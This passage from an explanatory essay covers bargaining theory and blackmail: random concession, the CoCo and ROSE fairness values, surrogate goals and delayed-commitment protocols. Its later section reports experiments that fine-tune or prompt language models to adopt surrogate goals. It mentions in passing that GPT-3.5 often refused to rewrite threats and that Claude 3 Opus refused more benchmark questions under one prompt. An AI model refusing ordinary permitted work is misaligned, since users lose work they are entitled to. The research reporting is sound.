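A proposer can use the same rule against a responder who insists on $9, by offering the $9 with a probability of at most 55%. Yudkowsky makes an exception for things that nobody designed to extract concessions, so a farmer should not turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain.

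People in experiments reject low offers more often than the formula prescribes. In one set of results that Yudkowsky cites, responders accepted $4 79% of the time, $3 45% of the time and $1 20% of the time. This may be sensible if some other responders accept low offers too readily. Suppose most people accept $3 with 70% probability. A proposer who tries to keep $7 then averages $4.90 from them, so he does better to offer $5. But if more than one person in 14 instead accepts $3 with 90% probability, he gains by demanding $7 from everybody. A responder who accepts low offers as often as the formula allows is therefore relying on others not to accept them more often.

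*Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* describes refusing $4 with 17% probability as a way to earn a reputation for rationality rather than for useful irrationality. This description is premature, because Yudkowsky concedes on his own page about the game that nobody has derived such a rule from a formal theory.

### From unfair offers to threats

The same idea extends to blackmail, using the earlier calculation of when Bob's threat is profitable. If a payment gains the blackmailer b, punishing a refusal costs him c, and the victim pays with probability p, he loses on average by threatening her whenever

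p < c/(b + c)

She can pay with any probability below that limit without giving him a reason to threaten her. The table gives the limit for four earlier examples, along with her average loss if she pays at the limit and a stubborn blackmailer threatens her anyway.

| Case | His gain if she pays | His cost of punishing | Limit on her chance of paying | Her average loss at the limit | Her loss if she always refuses |
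|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 50 | 1 | 1.96% | 98.2 | 100 |
| Counterfactual blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 60% | $120 million | $150 million |
| Baron and countess | 10 | 100 | 90.9% | 18.2 | 100 |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% | about $2,000 | $1,000,000 |

Random concession is a great improvement on flat refusal when carrying out the threat would badly hurt the blackmailer. The victim of mechanical blackmail can pay almost every time, and the blackmailer still loses on average by threatening her. Schwarz's example of the woman ruined for the sake of a dollar would also be less troubling under this rule, if the blackmailer lost much more than a dollar by ruining her.

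This repair barely helps Alice, because Bob loses so little by punishing her. Paying just under 2% of the time reduces her average loss to a stubborn Bob by less than 2. If he lost nothing by punishing her, she could never safely pay.

Even a 2% chance that Alice pays is too high if Bob can bluff, because any chance of payment makes bluffing profitable. Alice cannot tell a bluff from a real threat, so the only safe probability is zero.

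She also needs to know roughly what Bob would gain and lose. If she thinks he loses 1 by punishing her when he really loses 0.5, the true limit is just under 1%, and paying 1.9% of the time would make her a profitable target. Bob must also know how often she pays, or her restraint won't deter him.

*How to Give in to Threats (without incentivizing them)* (Samin, 2024) applies random concession to threats, ultimatums and commitments of every kind. In one example, a game of Chicken, a driver who goes straight gains 5 if the other swerves, the one who swerves loses 1, and both lose 100 in a crash. Samin takes the fair solution to be a coin toss over who swerves, which is worth 2 to each. If the other driver has committed to going straight, Samin's driver swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver averages about 1.85, less than the coin toss would give him. She averages a loss of about 4,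 compared with 100 if she never gave way. She can give way more often than the limit of c/(b + c) for blackmail because she only has to hold the other driver to his fair share of 2, whereas a blackmailer has no fair share and has to be held to zero.

Samin advises treating an opponent the same way even if he is as unresponsive as a stone with "Threat" written on it, and says a victim who knows nothing about his payoffs should refuse. A reader objects that anyone would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down the road, which gives blackmailers a reason to make themselves look like boulders. Samin answers that swerving for a natural boulder does not bring more boulders, but a person who has turned himself into one because he expects people to swerve is still making a threat. The distinction is sensible, but the victim has to know how the boulder came to be there to use it. Another reader notes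 that companies already blur the distinction by giving complaints to staff who have no authority to discuss terms.

A proposer can also exploit random acceptance by repeating his offers. If the responder draws a new random number each time, he can start with a tiny offer and raise it step by step until she accepts. If she vows to accept only a fair split after one rejection, he can open by demanding $9, which she accepts about half the time, and offer $5 if she refuses, for an average of about $7. Samin proposes that she reject every early offer, explain her rule, and apply it only to the final one. A reader replies that people sometimes improve an offer for honest reasons, such as discovering that their alternatives are worse than they thought, and that he knows of no rule that allows for this without being exploitable. A blackmail victim has the same problem if the blackmailer can renew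 his demand before acting on it, so she would have to let a single draw settle her answer for good.

Random concession deters only the blackmailers whom flat refusal would also deter. A commenter on Samin's post raises the familiar objection that Bob may ignore Alice's policy. If he does, random concession limits the harm, but only slightly with Alice's figures.

### What counts as a fair share

An even split of $10 is an obvious choice, but fairness is harder to define between people with different options. Some well-known definitions reward threats. One is the CoCo value, which assumes that the players can pay each other. It starts from the outcome if they fought, each trying to come out as far ahead of the other as possible. They then switch to the actions with the largest total payoff and split the gain equally.

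Suppose Alice can pay Bob any sum, and each unit is worth the same to both of them. Bob can either leave her alone or punish her, which would leave her 100 units worse off and him 1 unit worse off. In a fight he would punish her, because that puts him 99 units ahead of her. Leaving her alone saves them 101 units between them, so each should end up 50.5 units better off than in the fight, which means Alice pays Bob 49.5. If he discovers a torture that leaves her 1,000 units worse off and him still only 1, her "fair" payment rises to 499.5.

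A bargaining solution like this would benefit a utility-function inverter, an agent that threatens to bring about whatever its victim least wants, because the victim would have to concede more to an agent that can produce a worse outcome.

The ROSE ("random-order surplus extraction") value, which first appeared on LessWrong in 2022, removes this reward. In the simplest case, Alice can do nothing except pay Bob. He takes the action with the highest total payoff, and she owes him just enough to match what he would get by doing whatever suited him best. If she offered him nothing, he would leave her alone, since punishing her would lower his own payoff by 1. She therefore owes him nothing, however severe a punishment he could inflict. For this simple case, the ROSE value is provably the only solution that satisfies a short list of conditions, including that Bob cannot gain by acquiring a way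 to hurt her without lowering his own payoff, and that neither player does worse than they could guarantee on their own.

When both players have actions to choose, each has an equal chance of going first. The player with the first move picks a strategy and pays the other to cooperate with it, on the assumption that the other would otherwise just choose their own best reply. The second player then receives whatever more can be gained by cooperating fully. Averaged over the two orders, player 1 receives

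½M + ½(S₁ − S₂)

Here M is the largest total payoff the two players can achieve. S₁ is the most that player 1 can extract by going first. Each of player 1's strategies determines the highest total the two could then reach and player 2's highest possible payoff, and S₁ is the largest difference between these that any strategy gives. S₂ is defined the same way for player 2. If player 1 adds a torture that lowers player 2's payoff by an extra 100 whatever player 2 does, the highest total and player 2's highest payoff both fall by 100, so the difference stays the same and player 1 gains nothing from the torture.

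Honest sellers can also lose under the ROSE value. One reader's example is a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either hand it to Alice or throw it away. Throwing it away would bring him nothing, so she owes him about a cent, even if the ingredients cost him $1. To recover his costs, he has to agree a price with her before he bakes. As with the definitions of blackmail, the result depends on which moment is treated as the start of the interaction.

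The ROSE value protects Alice only from threats that Bob would not enjoy carrying out. If punishing her brought him 10, she would owe him 10 to refrain. The ROSE value also does not fully handle conditional threats, because they are hard to distinguish mathematically from conditional rewards. And if the players cannot pay each other in a common currency, a game may have several ROSE solutions, so they would have to bargain over which one to use.

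Applied to the basilisk, the ROSE value supports the judgement that Bob's demand is unfair. It would deter him only if he expected Alice to concede no more than it requires. To apply it, Alice would need to know Bob's options and how much he values each one. Nobody has shown that rational agents would have to adopt it.

Even agents who want a fair outcome may disagree about what is fair. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a four-round prisoner's dilemma between agents who can read each other's code. Each gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Alice thinks 12 points each is fair, while Bob thinks she should get 11 and he should get 13. If Alice accepts Bob's division, she gives others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. If neither accepts the other's division, each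 gets 8.

Yudkowsky suggests that Alice and Bob can settle for something like 10 for Alice and 11 for Bob. Bob gets less than the 12 that Alice considers fair for him, so he gains nothing by disagreeing with her idea of fairness, and Alice likewise gets less than the 11 that Bob considers fair for her. Both still do better than 8. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, states this idea more formally by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which they do not feel exploited.

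Armstrong proposed in the comments that each player should instead get what the other considers fair. Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, which is better for both. But Bob would get 12 no matter what he said Alice deserved, so he could reduce her share without reducing his own. One commenter objects that a spiteful opponent could do this to hurt her, and that even a tiny penalty for unfairness would prevent it. Yudkowsky's version wastes some of the gains, but it gives both players an incentive to be reasonable.

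This kind of compromise is much less useful when one side is making a threat. Alice thinks Bob deserves nothing, and any settlement that leaves him with a profit would reward him for threatening her. An intermediate bargain is safe only if he also suffers some loss.

### Giving blackmailers a harmless target

Another approach makes carried-out threats less harmful without changing the victim's willingness to give in. Tobias Baumann described it in 2017 as "surrogate goals". A surrogate goal is a harmless goal that someone adds to an agent's existing goals so that blackmailers threaten it instead of what the agent really values.

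*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a business owner who lets an AI make decisions for him. A rival tells the AI that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the local market. If the AI refuses, she may run the advertisements and damage the business. The owner can prevent this damage by making the AI care as much about stopping her from burning $100 of her own money as it does about stopping the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead. The AI is as likely to give in as before, but if it refuses and she carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

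The same change would help Alice if she had an AI acting for her. If the AI gives in to Bob's threats half the time, she loses 55 on average and Bob gains 24.5. If the AI has a surrogate goal, Bob can threaten something harmless instead, and he again loses 1 if he carries out the threat. His average gain is still 24.5, but her average loss falls to 5 because she loses only when the AI gives in.

This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that leaves no party worse off however the game is played. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea in a 2022 paper. Alice doesn't need to know how often her AI should give in, or whether Bob is likely to threaten it. With the surrogate goal, she would be no worse off if the AI always paid, and she would lose nothing instead of 100 if it always refused a stubborn Bob. Bob does equally well with or without the surrogate goal, so he has no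 reason to resist it. He would have a reason to resist a commitment never to give in, because it would end the payments he had been getting.

A surrogate goal does not discourage threats, because they remain as profitable as before. It also fails unless Bob, the blackmailer, believes that the AI is as averse to the harmless event as to the real punishment. This is hard to prove when everyone knows that Alice isn't. If she secretly told the AI to ignore harmless threats and Bob found out, he would go back to threatening the real punishment.

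Even a blackmailer who believes the AI has the surrogate goal has no reason to prefer the harmless target, since both threats take him the same effort and work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the AI could be slightly less willing to give in to threats against what its owner really values. But if a blackmailer overlooked the surrogate goal, the AI would then refuse more often than its owner wanted. The problem is more serious with a utility-function inverter, an agent that aims at whatever its victim disvalues most, because it will choose the harmless target only if the victim disvalues it more than anything else.

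Surrogate goals would be hard to use against the basilisk. Roko's donors are people, and a person cannot decide to dread a burning banknote as much as torture. A blackmailer with records detailed enough to predict a donor would probably know this. An AI's designer can choose its goals, and so could give a surrogate goal to an AI that might face acausal blackmail. The AI would then suffer less when it refused, but it would give in as often as before.

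### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal accurately. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a place in its online directory. In the ordinary threat, the company will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant; in the surrogate threat, it will burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also included a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

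A successful model has to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it originally gave in to the ordinary one. It should also keep ignoring pointless threats, and burning money should not start to affect its answers in other situations. The team sampled 20 answers for each scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The team changed the instructions to get more varied and sensible behaviour, so the experiments do not show how these models respond to blackmail by default.

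The team compared four methods:

- **Simple prompt:** instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer ordinary ones. The team did this only with GPT-3.5, using 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three steps:** a model decides whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and then responds to the rewritten version. Each step takes place in a separate conversation.
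- **Three steps with trained translation:** the same procedure, but with a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 71 scenarios to do the rewriting.

Because the conversations are separate, the model makes its decision without the information that the original threat was harmless. With that information, it might be less likely to give in, and the surrogate goal would no longer match the real one.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely. The three-step method came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The team measured the match by the average squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in. If the true value were 0.001, the probabilities would differ by about three percentage points. The results for the three-step method on GPT-3.5 are unreliable because the model refused to rewrite threats so often that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable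 answers. Surprisingly, training GPT-3.5 on its own answers worked better than training it on answers from the more powerful GPT-4.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The team wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which nobody made a threat but a model could still stop money from being burned, such as by opposing an art installation that burns banknotes. By a rough conversion from the squared differences, the three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when the models reasoned in writing before answering, and by more than 10 when they did not. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points.

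The simple prompt also lowered some models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Claude 3 Opus did much worse, apparently because it refused more of the questions, while GPT-4 was unaffected. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on these scores.

These experiments show that a fairly simple procedure can make a language model treat a harmless threat like a real one. They tested only the target's responses, so they provide no evidence that a blackmailer would believe in the surrogate goal or choose to threaten it. The models were well behind the best available by the time the paper appeared in April 2026. Every scenario allowed only two responses, giving in or not. A real business might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of its own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.

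### Delaying commitments

One proposed protocol would make commitment races less dangerous by giving everyone time to reconsider. It relies on a shared system for recording commitments, such as a blockchain or an international body, which can establish when each one was published. The rules are:

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, its maker submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw it. Everyone sees the decision only after the delay. Anyone who learns it earlier can cancel the commitment.
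3. The decision can depend on what someone else decides, but only if the other person's commitment becomes binding first.

Suppose that Alice and Bob are playing Chicken. A crash costs each of them 100, and if only one swerves, that driver loses 20 and the other gains 10. The protocol's delay is one minute. Alice commits to going straight one second into the game, and Bob does the same a second later, before he has seen her commitment. They would crash without the protocol, but it lets Bob submit a decision to withdraw if Alice does not. Alice cannot make her decision depend on his, because her commitment becomes binding first. She decides to go straight, so his commitment lapses and he swerves.

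The seal matters because a driver who could reveal her decision early would win the race again. For the same reason, nobody can shorten the delay.

A fourth rule allows a better deal. Bob can let Alice's decision depend on a commitment he makes later, though she may decline. He might offer that if she stops her car, he will also stop, publicly admit that she is the braver driver and pay her 1. She would then get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20.

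The protocol does not force anyone to be sensible. Bob could still go straight, hoping that Alice will lose her nerve or that he will build a reputation for ruthlessness. A driver could also bypass the seal by announcing her decision and having a trusted agent submit it for her, so that nobody else could prove what it was before the deadline. The greatest obstacle is adoption, because people can make commitments outside the protocol. Everyone would need a strong reason to use the same system, and agents who already had an advantage in making commitments would have little reason to join.

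Even if everyone used it, the protocol would mostly prevent collisions, not threats. It favours whoever publishes first, so a blackmailer who committed first could expect his victim to withdraw her refusal. Alice would seem to have the advantage over Bob, since she can register a refusal long before he exists. But that advantage depends on Bob accepting the authority of a system set up before his time, and he could avoid it by making his commitment in his own code. In Roko's scenario the two also never exchange messages, so neither could check a register for what the other had decided.
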